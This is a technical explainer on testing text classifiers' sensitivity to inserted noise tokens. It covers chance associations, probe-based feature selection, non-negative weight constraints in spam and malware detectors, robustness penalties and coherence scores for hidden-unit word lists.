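Standard bag-of-words software drops unfamiliar words, so inserting one doesn't change the document vector or the score. A sensitivity of zero then provides no information about the network. Other classifiers map every unfamiliar word to one shared "unknown" input, so the inserted token has whatever effect the network learned for that input.

The choice between a token never seen in training and the "unknown" token can matter a great deal. *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms* (Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues, 2022) found this with BBC news stories. The researchers trained networks on text without punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), then tested them on the full text. In one version, the vocabulary included the removed tokens, although they never occurred in training. In the other, the vocabulary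 left them out, so they became "unknown". The networks had seen the "unknown" token in training, because the researchers had dropped the rarest 10% of training words from the vocabulary.

The table shows accuracy for a convolutional network and an LSTM, a network that reads words in order. "Cleaned" means the test text had the same words removed as the training text.

| Network | In vocabulary: cleaned | In vocabulary: full text | "Unknown": cleaned | "Unknown": full text |
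|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fixed word vectors | 94.8% | 88.5% | 95.7% | 66.0% |
| LSTM, trainable word vectors | 95.3% | 92.7% | 96.8% | 72.9% |
| Convolutional, fixed word vectors | 96.2% | 95.0% | 97.4% | 86.8% |
| Convolutional, trainable word vectors | 96.6% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 91.7% |

The number of unknown tokens probably explains much of the difference. They made up nearly half of the full text, compared with about 4% of the cleaned text. The in-vocabulary words also had vectors pretrained on other text. A single unknown token would have a much smaller effect, and a bag-of-words network might respond differently.

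#### Tokens absent from the training documents

A token can have its own place in the vocabulary without occurring in any training document. For a hidden unit's weight w(t), training uses the gradient

∂L/∂w(t) = Σ δ(x) × x(t)

where L is the total error that training tries to reduce, δ(x) is how quickly the error changes with the unit's weighted sum in document x, and x(t) is the token's count. Since the count is always zero, so is the gradient, and the documents never change the weight.

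Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update, can still reduce it. If each update removes 0.01% of a weight, about 37% of its starting value is left after 10,000 updates.

This can distort a comparison between constrained and unconstrained networks. Suppose all starting weights are random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, and the constrained network resets the negative ones to zero. The average weight for an absent token is then 0.0125 in the constrained network and 0 in the unconstrained one. With 100 active hidden units whose outgoing weights are all 1, inserting the token raises the constrained score by about 1.25. In the unconstrained network, positive and negative weights mostly cancel, so the score typically changes by about 0.3 in either direction.

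Neither network learned anything about the token, but an experimenter might still conclude that the constraint made the network more sensitive to noise. Setting the token's starting weights to zero in both networks avoids this mistake.

#### Tokens scattered through the training documents

To find out whether a network overfits, an experimenter can insert each noise token into randomly chosen training documents before training begins. Suppose there are 500 grain stories and 500 oil stories, and each token goes into 10% of them. On average it occurs in 50 stories of each class, but the actual numbers vary. The difference between the two class rates has a standard error of

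√(0.1 × 0.9/500 + 0.1 × 0.9/500) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. A difference of 2 points is therefore quite ordinary for a single token. Among 200 such tokens, the largest difference will be roughly 5 points. That token might occur in 62 grain stories and 38 oil stories.

Because of this difference, training gives the token a weight. If a classifier has no hidden units and starts by giving every story a 50% probability of being about grain, each of the 62 grain stories pushes the token's weight up by 0.5 and each of the 38 oil stories pushes it down by 0.5, a net push of 12 towards grain. As the classifier learns the weights for "wheat" and "oil", its errors shrink and so does the push.

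Training continues to adjust the weights to fit stories that the real words don't explain. If a token happens to occur in several grain stories that never mention grain words, the network can reduce its training error by giving the token a large weight. Even a token that occurs equally often in both classes can get a weight this way.

In new documents, the token is equally likely to occur in either class, so this weight won't help on average. Sensitivity to scattered tokens therefore measures overfitting. More training data should reduce it, because having four times as many stories halves the standard error of the difference. More data doesn't shrink the starting weights of a token that is absent from training.

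### How large can chance associations become?

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, calculated how many uninformative tokens will seem informative. They used the logarithm of the ratio between a token's frequencies in the two classes. In naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up evidence from each word, this log-ratio is the token's weight. For a token with the same true frequency p in both classes, its variance is approximately

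σ² = (1/D₀ + 1/D₁) × (1/p − 1)

where D₀ and D₁ are the amounts of text in each class. Counting documents, with 500 per class and p = 0.1, gives σ = 0.19. The token found in 62 grain stories and 38 oil stories has a log-ratio of 0.49, or about 2.6 standard deviations.

The expected number of tokens with a log-ratio above some value γ is V × (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where V is the number of uninformative tokens and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For γ = 0.4, this is 3.5 with 200 tokens and 350 with 20,000, so a large vocabulary will contain many misleading words even if any given word is unlikely to be misleading.

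Rare tokens can have larger log-ratios. If p is 0.01, σ rises to 0.63, although the standard error of the difference in class rates is only 0.6 percentage points. The normal approximation is less reliable here, because such a token occurs in only about five documents per class.

Kuleshov and colleagues also estimated how many insertions would change a prediction by dividing the weight of the evidence in the document by the weight of the strongest uninformative token. If the evidence for oil has a total weight of 3 and the strongest of the 200 tokens has a weight of about 0.5, six copies would cancel it. This assumes that every copy counts, but their own naive Bayes classifier recorded only whether a word was present, so copies after the first would have no effect. Cancelling the evidence would then take about eight different tokens, with one copy of each.

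Their experiments replaced about 10% of the words in a text with synonyms chosen to cause errors. On spam from the TREC 2007 collection, this reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes from 97.1% to 15.1%. With random changes, accuracy was 97.7%. The largest loss from random changes in any of their text experiments was 6.7 percentage points, for naive Bayes on fake news. The effect of the most influential of 200 tokens is therefore not a measure of the average effect.

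Kuleshov and colleagues attribute their classifiers' errors mainly to chance associations, but add that synonyms can also differ in real ways. For example, "awfully" occurs in both "awfully great deal" and "awfully bad". Their accuracy figures don't separate these explanations. Noise tokens would separate them better, because any association between a noise token and a class is due to chance.

### Random probes in feature selection

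Researchers also use meaningless inputs to decide which real inputs a model should keep. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes adding a random variable, called a probe, to the data and discarding real variables that are no more relevant than the probe. In one application it reviews, researchers added three random variables and removed every real variable with a smaller weight than one of them.

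The same approach could set the cut-off for a word list. Unit A in the toy network has a weight of 0.3 for zq1, so "wheat" (2.0) and "harvest" (1.5) would stay on the list, while "said" (0.1) would not. This only makes sense if the noise token occurred in training, because otherwise the cut-off would depend on a random starting weight.

A single probe may have an unusually small or large weight by chance. *When Features Beat Noise* (2025) therefore adds several noise variables, resamples the data many times and compares each real feature with the strongest noise variable in each sample. It keeps features that exceed this maximum consistently enough to pass a statistical test. This standard is demanding when there are many noise variables, and it may exclude words that are only weakly related to a class.

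A less strict rule compares the percentage of real words a method selects with the percentage of noise tokens it selects. If it selects 50% of the real words and 5% of the noise tokens, probably no more than about 10% (5/50) of the selected real words are irrelevant. Guyon and Elisseeff describe using a limit on this ratio to decide when to stop adding variables.

#### A text collection with 10,053 probes

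Researchers have tried probes on a large scale with real text. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Dexter* (2008) is a collection of Reuters stories in which the task is to recognise those about corporate acquisitions. It has 9,947 inputs for word stems and 10,053 probes, but only 150 training stories per class. If a probe appeared in 10% of the stories, the difference between its rates in the two classes would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The organisers drew the probes according to Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare (*Results of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*).

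The collection also contains 2,562 word stems that don't occur in any of its stories. A network trained on the full vocabulary would have untrained weights for these stems and weights learned from the scattered probes.

*Dexter* was one of five datasets in a 2003 competition. In *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues concluded that removing meaningless inputs, called probes, was not critical for good classification. One Bayesian neural network entry used 96.8% of all inputs, more than half of them probes, and had an average error rate of 8.4% over the five datasets. Another entry from the same researcher used 4.7% of the inputs and had an error rate of 8.2%.

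The test data also contained probes, so at their normal frequency the probes evidently did little harm to predictions. Guyon and colleagues say that strong regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data, kept such models from overfitting. But the competition didn't measure how much adding a probe changed a score. A network can be sensitive to a token even if the token changes few of its predictions.

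### Inserting several copies into the toy networks

A single copy of a noise token may have too little effect to change the class, so experimenters can add more. The table shows how adding zq1 to "oil said" and zq2 to "wheat said" affects their scores.

| Copies added | "oil said" + zq1, unconstrained | "oil said" + zq1, constrained | "wheat said" + zq2, unconstrained | "wheat said" + zq2, constrained |
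|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | −0.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −1.4 | −0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.3 | 1.1 |

For "oil said", adding zq1 changes the class after six copies in the unconstrained network and after five in the constrained one. For "wheat said", five copies of zq2 change the unconstrained network's prediction to oil, but the constrained network's score stays at 1.1 however many copies are added.

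The constraint therefore stops noise tokens from influencing the classifier in one direction but not the other. In the constrained network, a noise token can change a story's classification from oil to grain, but not from grain to oil. A spam filter with the same constraint could still reject legitimate mail because of meaningless tokens.

This limit on noise tokens applies only to networks with a single score. If a network has separate scores for grain and oil, noise tokens can change its predictions in both directions.

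The table also shows why the effect of one copy doesn't predict the effect of several. The first zq2 lowers the unconstrained score of "wheat said" by 0.3. At that rate, changing the class would take eight copies. But after the second copy, unit B also becomes active, and each further copy lowers the score by 0.7. For "oil said", the effect of zq1 shrinks instead, because unit B stops responding before unit A becomes active.

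### Controls for a fair comparison

#### Real words of the same frequency

A sensitivity of 0.2 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the network's sensitivity to real words. Those words should occur in about as many training documents as the noise token, because the size of a chance association depends on frequency.

One option is to shuffle a real word's counts across the training documents. *Probing for sparse and fast variable selection with model-based boosting* (2017) recommends this because the shuffled copy has the same distribution of counts as the original. Shuffling removes any real connection with the class, but it also removes the word's connections with other words and with document length. A shuffled "Arabia", for example, would no longer tend to occur with "Saudi".

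The number of copies of the token should also be realistic. If a token never occurred more than once in a training document, inserting six copies tests the network on input unlike its training data.

#### Comparable scores

The toy networks' scores are on different scales, so their sensitivities aren't directly comparable. Dividing each score change by the difference between typical scores for the two classes corrects for this. Adding one zq1 to "oil said" changes its score by 0.4 in the unconstrained network and 0.2 in the constrained one. The score differences between "wheat said" and "oil said" are 3.9 and 2.0, so the corrected sensitivities are nearly equal, at 10.3% and 10.0%.

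Converting scores to probabilities doesn't solve the problem. With a sigmoid output, raising the score from 0 to 0.4 increases the probability by 9.9 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 5.4 increases it by only 0.2 points. A network with more extreme scores would therefore seem less sensitive. This may also help explain why Prabhakaran and colleagues found that names had less effect on comments with higher toxicity scores.

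With a softmax output, the experimenter should measure the difference between class scores, since only that affects the prediction.

#### Several training runs

Two networks trained on the same documents can end up with different weights because they start from different random values. Calvo and Ceccatto estimated how much this randomness affects the performance of neural document classifiers. Sensitivity to inserted tokens probably varies between runs too, so a small difference between one constrained and one unconstrained network is weak evidence that the constraint caused it.

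The experimenter should repeat the training and scatter the noise tokens anew between runs. If the tokens stay in the same documents, every run contains the same chance associations. Within each run, both networks should train on identical documents, with the tokens in the same places.

The networks should also have the same number of hidden units, because if a constrained network has fewer, its lower sensitivity could be due to its size. In *Some Experimental Results on Feed-Forward Networks for Text Classification*, Bergmair (2004) set out to study the trade-off between two design principles, that a network with few hidden units can filter out noise and that one with many can solve more complex problems.

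#### Document length

Many classifiers scale each document vector to a length of one, so that long documents don't produce larger sums just because they contain more words. In a document with three different words, each has a value of 1/√3, or 0.577. Adding a fourth word reduces each value to 0.5, so the score can change even if the new word has a weight of zero.

Scaling can undo the protection that non-negative weights provide. With scaled vectors, the constrained toy network gives "wheat said" a score of 0.48. Adding two copies of zq2, whose weight is zero, reduces the values of "wheat" and "said" from 0.707 to 0.408, so the score falls to −0.14 and the prediction changes to oil. In the unconstrained network, all the biases are zero, so scaling changes the size of the score but not its sign, and it still takes five copies to change the class.

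To separate the two effects, the experimenter can repeat the insertion with the token's weights set to zero and subtract the resulting change in score from the original change. The difference is the effect of the weights. For zq2 in the constrained network, the difference is zero, so the whole change in score comes from the scaling.

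## What inserted tokens show about constrained and unconstrained networks

The most direct comparison would be to train the same bag-of-words network on the same documents with and without non-negative weights, then insert the same noise tokens into new documents. Published experiments of exactly this kind are hard to find. Chorowski and Zurada applied the constraint to networks for Reuters stories, but mainly to learn whether it made a network easier to understand. The comparison must therefore rely on related evidence, mostly from spam filters and malware detectors, and from networks trained under other restrictions.

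### Spam filters with and without negative weights

In the closest experiment, from *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained two spam filters on each of the TREC email collections from 2006 and 2007. The filters used logistic regression with 10,000 inputs, which recorded whether each of the most common words was present. In each pair, only one filter could have negative weights.

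They then took the words that the unconstrained filter treated as the strongest signs of legitimate mail, added them to spam messages, and counted how many messages the filters no longer caught.

| | 2006, unconstrained | 2006, constrained | 2007, unconstrained | 2007, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, nothing added | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Share of spam caught, nothing added | 99.3% | 82.0% | 99.9% | 94.0% |
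| Share of flagged messages that are spam | 97.4% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Added words after which the filter misses all spam | 7 | no number is enough | 4 | no number is enough |

The result for the constrained filters was certain in advance, because added words can't lower a single score computed with non-negative weights. The experiment was needed to measure how much accuracy filters lose when they are constrained this way, and on the 2006 collection the loss was large. The constrained filter missed 18% of spam even when no words were added. If the test messages contained the same proportion of spam as the whole collection, it also flagged about 15% of legitimate mail.

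Both kinds of error occur because the constrained filter can't use words common in legitimate mail to offset words common in spam, just as the constrained toy network ignores "oil" in "wheat oil said". An unconstrained filter can do this when a legitimate email contains a few words common in spam. The constrained filter uses legitimate mail only to set how much evidence of spam it needs to flag a message.

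Fleshman and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is acceptable in security products because the constraint mainly causes missed detections, which bother users less than false alarms. This argument fits their malware results better than their spam results, in which the constrained filters also produced more false alarms.

#### Informative words are not noise

Unlike noise tokens, which are associated with a class only by chance, the seven words really do occur more often in legitimate mail. By Kuleshov and colleagues' formula for chance associations, a meaningless token that occurs in 1% of messages in a collection the size of the 2006 one would typically have a naive Bayes weight of about 0.11 in either direction. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam has a weight of 2.3. Seven such words shift the score by about 16, while seven random noise tokens typically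 shift it by 0.3 because their weights partly cancel out.

*Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) also reports that, for text classifiers in general, corrupting the important words in a document lowered accuracy more than corrupting random ones. The spam experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how an unconstrained filter reacts to a typical noise token.

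Fleshman and colleagues added words only to spam, so their figures don't show how easily added words would cause a classifier to flag legitimate mail as spam. The constraint gives no protection against such false alarms, as in the constrained toy network.

#### Two differences between the filters

The filters differed in more than the sign of their weights. Fleshman and colleagues trained the unconstrained ones with lasso, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and described no such penalty for the constrained ones. Lasso could raise the number of words needed by shrinking the weights, or lower it by concentrating the weight of several related words on one of them.

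The missing lasso penalty may also explain part of the loss in accuracy, since a filter trained without it can overfit more. Training an unconstrained filter without lasso, or a constrained one with it, would have separated the effect of the constraint from that of the penalty.

There are also other ways to make an unconstrained classifier harder to influence. Fleshman and colleagues describe earlier work by Kołcz and Teo, who kept weights as even as possible during training so that no single word had much influence. Changing a prediction is still possible, but it takes more words.

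None of the spam filters had hidden units. A hidden layer can combine words in ways that logistic regression can't, so a network with one could lose more or less accuracy than these filters did.

### A filler that counted as evidence

While studying malware, Fleshman and colleagues accidentally came closer to a test with meaningless tokens. They used MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program file byte by byte and classifies it as harmless or malicious. Its inputs must all be the same length, so a special end-of-file value fills the unused positions, up to a total length of 2.1 million. This filler has no meaning and should not affect the classification.

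The researchers added content to 1,000 malicious files and measured how often the classification changed to harmless. It changed for 95.4% of the files in the unconstrained network and 0.6% in the constrained network. Without added content, the constrained network was less accurate, at 89.4% compared with 94.1%.

Six files is a small number, but the expected number was zero. Fleshman and colleagues examined these cases and found that both networks had learned to treat the filler as slight evidence that a file is malicious, probably because malicious files in the training data were shorter on average than harmless ones and therefore contained more filler.

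The six files were small, and the added content made up half of each enlarged file. The files still changed class when the researchers added random bytes instead, so the cause was what the new bytes replaced, not what they contained.

#### Why the constraint did not prevent it

An addition is guaranteed not to lower the score only if the rest of the input stays the same. In a fixed-length input, the rest changes because each new byte replaces a filler value. If the filler has a positive weight, replacing it removes its contribution and can lower the score.

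A small invented network shows the effect. It reads ten positions, has a bias of −1.0, and classifies a document as malicious if the score is positive. A document has four words with a total weight of 0.8 and six fillers with a weight of 0.05 each.

| Input | From words | From filler | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words, 6 fillers | 0.8 | 0.30 | −1.0 | 0.10 |
| 4 words, 3 noise tokens with zero weight, 3 fillers | 0.8 | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.05 |

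The noise tokens change the class even though their weights are zero and no other weight is negative. An experimenter who saw only the two scores might conclude that the network had learned something about these tokens.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest setting the filler's embedding, the list of eight numbers that represents it in the network, to zero throughout training. The filler then adds nothing to any weighted sum, whatever the other weights are. If all other embeddings and weights are non-negative, zero is also the lowest contribution any value can make, so replacing filler can't lower a sum. In the invented network, the score would be −0.2 both with and without the noise tokens. The document would therefore be classified as harmless even before the noise was added, so the change makes the classification stable but not necessarily correct.

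This explanation is hard to reconcile with MalConv's max pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file. The six files were small, so they presumably still had plenty of filler after the addition, and the strongest response to filler alone should have stayed the same. Any added content alters the boundary between the file's last bytes and the filler, which may have caused the change.

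The same problem can arise in text classifiers that pad short documents to a fixed length. An experimenter can check for this by replacing some of the padding with a token whose embedding is also zero. If the score changes, the network is reacting to the loss of padding.

### Fewer hidden units

Other restrictions, such as using few hidden units, might also make a network less sensitive to noise. To study the trade-off between filtering noise and solving complex problems, Bergmair designed an experiment with word frequencies in which input noise and task complexity both increase.

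In a bag-of-words network, a small hidden layer doesn't limit how many words can influence the output. Even a single hidden unit has an incoming weight for every word, so training can give a noise token a weight because of a chance association. The constrained toy network has only one hidden unit and still responds to zq1.

A small hidden layer limits how words can combine. A large network can memorise the label of one training story by using a unit that becomes active only when a noise token occurs together with a few particular words. A network with five hidden units has few units to spare for this. Using fewer units should therefore reduce overfitting that depends on combinations of tokens, but not overfitting that depends on single tokens.

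The effect of inserting a token that never occurs in training depends on the outgoing weights. In the earlier example with random starting weights and outgoing weights of 1, inserting such a token typically changed the score by 0.3 with 100 hidden units. With 10 units, the change would be about 0.09. But larger networks often have smaller outgoing weights, and if those in the 100-unit network were 0.1, its score would change by only 0.03.

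Forbidding negative weights can also reduce the number of hidden units a network uses. *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits* describes networks with identical structures, trained on the same task with and without the constraint. In the constrained network, weights shrank and some input and hidden units became inactive. These units stayed inactive because the error signals that drive training had also weakened. The unconstrained network was slightly more accurate, at 99.8% on the training data and 99.6% on the test data.

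These networks modeled nerve circuits rather than classifying text, but the result matters for any comparison of sensitivity. Two networks with the same number of hidden units may not use the same number. If half the units in the constrained network never activate, it may respond less to a noise token only because the token has fewer routes to the output. Experimenters can check this by counting the units that are active for at least one document.

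### Penalising sensitivity during training

Another approach is to train a network directly to be less sensitive. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, did this with a convolutional network that classifies short texts, mostly reviews. In addition to the usual loss L, training minimises the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the last hidden layer h:

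L + λ × ‖∂L/∂h‖

The gradient is large if a small change in the hidden units would change the loss a lot. Training penalises large gradients, and λ determines how strongly.

Li and colleagues tested the networks by replacing randomly chosen words with a placeholder. The table shows accuracy with no words replaced and with a 30% chance of replacing each word. Dropout, the usual alternative, here switches off half of the hidden units at random during training.

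| Training method | Product reviews, 0% | Product reviews, 30% | Film reviews, 0% | Film reviews, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 83.2% | 77.9% | 80.5% | 76.5% |
| Dropout | 83.2% | 79.3% | 80.3% | 76.5% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 83.4% | 79.3% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 82.9% | 79.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Dropout and penalty, λ = 0.01 | 83.3% | 79.7% | 80.6% | 77.3% |

Combining dropout with the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 5.3 to 3.6 percentage points on product reviews, but only from 4.0 to 3.3 points on film reviews. The strongest penalty also slightly reduced the drop on film reviews, to 3.8 points, but only because accuracy was lower to begin with. A small drop after a change to the input therefore doesn't always mean the network is better.

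Li and colleagues report that their method gave the best result in 15 of 16 comparisons across four datasets and four levels of replacement. But they tried several values of λ and several dropout rates, and the best penalised network was often only a few tenths of a point better than the best one with dropout, a difference that could easily come from chance.

The benefit was larger when the test texts came from a different source than the training texts. Networks trained on film reviews without any restriction classified 67.5% of product reviews correctly. The penalty raised this to as much as 72.0%, and dropout to as much as 71.6%. For networks trained on product reviews and tested on film reviews, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.5% at best.

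Replacing words is also a different test from inserting noise tokens. If the placeholder replaces "terrible", the network loses information about the review, and even an ideal classifier would make more mistakes. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of missing words and an unfamiliar placeholder. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy, not the change in score, so the results don't show how much the penalty reduced sensitivity.

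#### A gap in the penalty

Li and colleagues explain that the penalty applies to the hidden layer because words are either present or absent, which makes a penalty on the input mathematically harder. This choice leaves the weights from the words to the hidden units unrestricted.

A low penalty doesn't prove that a network is less sensitive to its input, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can lower the penalty without changing the scores. If training made the filters' weights and biases 10 times as large and the outgoing weights a tenth as large, the network would compute the same scores, but the gradient with respect to the hidden layer, and therefore the penalty, would be a tenth as large.

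With a softmax output, the penalty also depends on how confident the network is. The gradient for a hidden unit is

∂L/∂h = Σ (p_k − y_k) × v_k

where p_k is the probability of class k, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and v_k is the unit's outgoing weight to class k. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero whatever the weights are. The penalty therefore acts mainly on texts that the network classifies wrongly or with little confidence.

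### Punctuation, common words and BERT

Few of the experiments so far involve networks pretrained on large amounts of other text. Miyajiwala and colleagues included one, BERT, when they trained networks on cleaned text and then tested them on the full text. On BBC news, restoring the missing punctuation and stop words did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which was 97.7% on cleaned text and 98.0% on full text. The same change made the LSTM and the convolutional network less accurate.

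The table shows results for three other collections. Results for the LSTM and the convolutional network are from the version in which the added words were in the vocabulary and the word vectors were trainable. Each cell gives accuracy on cleaned text, then on full text.

| Network | Film reviews | Questions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 75.9% → 75.6% | 74.0% → 55.9% | 58.9% → 59.1% |
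| LSTM | 77.4% → 76.0% | 73.4% → 57.5% | 59.7% → 58.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% → 86.8% | 85.6% → 55.2% | 65.0% → 65.4% |

The question task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. Standard stop word lists usually include "who", "where" and "how", which are some of the best clues, so the large drop for questions doesn't show that the networks are sensitive to noise. BERT's accuracy was 96.9% when it trained on the full questions. The added words also more than double the number of tokens in the cleaned test questions.

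BERT's improvement on film reviews probably has a similar explanation. Stop-word lists often include "not", and BERT had learned in its earlier training how "not" affects a sentence.

A milder version of the test left the stop words in the training text and removed mainly punctuation and capital letters. Adding these back lowered BERT's accuracy on questions from 96.2% to 86.4%, while the other two networks improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Punctuation is closer to noise, because a question mark doesn't indicate whether the answer is a person or a place. But this version of BERT distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, so the capitals may have caused part of the drop.

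BERT generally did worse with missing words than with extra ones. After training on full BBC stories, its accuracy was 98.2% on full stories and 92.9% on stories without punctuation and stop words. Common words with little meaning of their own evidently affect how BERT processes the words around them. In the input to a bag-of-words network, words don't affect how other words are represented, though the network's hidden units can still combine them.

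#### Recent tests of spam filters

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) designed tests for six kinds of neural spam filter, including one built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used three email collections, including TREC 2007, and altered messages at the level of characters, words, sentences and AI-written paragraphs.

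Their method ranks words by how much they affect the filter's output, to find the most effective changes. Tests of this kind measure how a filter performs against someone trying to mislead it. To measure how it responds to irrelevant text in general, an experimenter would also need to insert randomly chosen tokens and average the results.

Hotoğlu and colleagues also review a study by Ozkan and others of two older kinds of filter, naive Bayes and support vector machines. Adding or substituting words lowered accuracy considerably, while splitting or disguising words had limited effects. A disguised word often becomes a string the filter has never seen, much like a noise token, so the result fits the distinction between informative words and noise. However, disguising a word also removes the original, so it is not purely an insertion.

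### What a gap in sensitivity can mean

Suppose an experimenter inserts single noise tokens, and the constrained network's score changes half as much as the unconstrained network's. This can happen even if both networks have overfitted equally, so it doesn't by itself show that the constrained network has overfitted less.

#### Weights that cannot cancel

A hypothetical classifier has one score and no hidden units, and its noise tokens have random weights with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The constrained version is identical, except that all negative weights are set to zero. The table shows the average absolute change in each version's score after inserting different numbers of noise tokens, with no token repeated.

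| Tokens inserted | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 7.98 |

With one inserted token, the constrained classifier seems half as sensitive as the unconstrained one, because half of its weights for noise tokens are zero and the rest are as large as before. With 100 tokens, it seems five times as sensitive, because its positive weights add up, while the unconstrained classifier's positive and negative weights mostly cancel. Training would lower the constrained classifier's bias to allow for the usual number of noise tokens, but a document with many more would still get a much higher score.

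How developers enforce the constraint also matters. *MonoNet*, a design for networks that are easier to interpret, trains a number v for each weight and uses e^v as the weight, but only in the layers after a chosen hidden layer. If a developer used the same method for the weights from words, no noise token could have a weight of exactly zero. A token that never occurred in training would be especially misleading, because if v started near zero and nothing changed it, the token's weight would be about 1, half the weight of "wheat" in the toy network.

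An experimenter can recognise this pattern from the signed changes in the score. If inserting noise tokens only ever raises the score, and by an amount proportional to the number of tokens, the gap probably comes from the constraint itself.

#### Less overfitting

If a restriction mainly removes overfitting, accuracy on new documents should stay the same or improve. The penalty used by Li and colleagues fits this pattern, although the improvements on unaltered texts were very small. The accuracy of the constrained spam filters, however, fell by 13.9 and 6.1 percentage points, which suggests that the constraint removed useful evidence as well as any chance associations.

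Varying the amount of training data is a further check. More data weakens chance associations in both networks, so the absolute gap in their sensitivity should shrink whether it comes from overfitting or from missing negative weights. The ratio of their sensitivities is therefore more informative. If the constrained classifier stays half as sensitive as the unconstrained one at every amount of data, the constraint is probably just setting half of the weights to zero.

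#### A different score scale

Another experiment by Fleshman and colleagues shows that differences in scale can make the same network look either robust or fragile. They trained image classifiers with non-negative weights in the last layers and one sigmoid per class, then scaled the outputs to add up to 1. They altered images to make the networks choose a particular wrong class.

On a collection with 100 classes, one method succeeded for 93% of images and another for 99% with no minimum probability required for the wrong class. The success rate fell to zero once the wrong class needed a probability of about 2%. Fleshman and colleagues think the altered images made the probabilities of all classes nearly equal, so a tiny difference decided the prediction.

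This network looks very fragile if judged by the number of flips, but very robust if judged only by the number of confident mistakes. The same could happen with text, so experimenters should report both the flip rate and the change in score. The researchers also say that stronger methods defeat the constraint in tasks with several classes.

#### A real use of document length

A network may also respond to a noise token because the token carries information about the class. Suppose grain stories average 200 words and oil stories 100, and an experimenter inserts one noise token per 100 words into the training documents. Grain stories then contain two noise tokens on average and oil stories one. Although the experimenter ignored class when inserting the tokens, their number helps predict it because longer documents contain more of them.

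A positive weight for this token would be correct, and more training data wouldn't remove it. An unconstrained network could learn such a weight for either class, but a constrained network with a single score could learn it only for the class that the score supports. The resulting gap would not be caused by overfitting. Inserting the same number of tokens into every document, regardless of length, avoids the problem.

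MalConv's filler is harder to judge. Although the filler itself has no meaning, its amount is useful evidence if malicious files are generally shorter than harmless ones, but misleading if they were shorter only in the training collection. The researchers could find out by testing the network on files from another source, with and without the filler's embedding set to zero, and by comparing malicious and harmless files of the same length.

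## Checking whether a word list is right

A word list is coherent if its words belong together in meaning, and faithful if they correctly describe what makes the hidden unit respond. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for explanations in general, calling an explanation plausible if it seems logical to its audience, whether or not it reflects how the model works.

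Two invented hidden units show how far coherence and faithfulness can diverge. Both have a bias of zero.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Top three words |
|---|---|---|
| E | wheat 1.2, harvest 1.1, barley 1.0, and 0.9 for each of 40 reporters' surnames | wheat, harvest, barley |
| F | wheat 2.0, floppy 1.9, hockey 1.8, and 0 for all other words | wheat, floppy, hockey |

Suppose that out of 1,000 articles, 50 contain at least one of unit E's top three words, 400 contain one of the surnames, and 20 contain both. Unit E is then active in 430 articles, and only 50 of them (12%) contain a listed word. The unit responds mostly to reporters' names, although its list suggests a grain unit. Unit F is active in exactly those articles that contain "wheat", "floppy" or "hockey", even though its list looks like a mistake.

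Testing faithfulness is usually harder than testing coherence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can't directly observe how a language model reaches a decision, so they use indirect tests whose conclusions vary between tasks and models. A first-layer unit in a bag-of-words network is easier to test because its weights and bias fully determine its output. Anyone who has them can compare the list's predictions with the unit's actual output.

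### Scoring coherence with word vectors

*Sparse Boltzmann Machines with Structure Learning as Applied to Text Analysis* proposed an automatic coherence score in 2016. For each hidden unit, the method takes the ten words with the largest absolute weights and looks up their vectors in word2vec, a published set of word vectors learned from news text. The unit's score is the average cosine similarity over all 45 pairs of these words. Cosine similarity is close to 1 for words used in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated words. The model's score is the average over all its units.

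The paper used this score to compare three models of the same size. In the first, every hidden unit has a weight for every word. The second started the same way, but the researchers removed its smallest weights step by step and retrained it. In the third, the sparse model, each unit connects only to words that are strongly related to it.

| Collection | Fully connected | Pruned | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
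| Research papers (NIPS) | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.124 |
| Articles from CiteULike | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.173 |
| New York Times | 0.141 | 0.142 | 0.143 |

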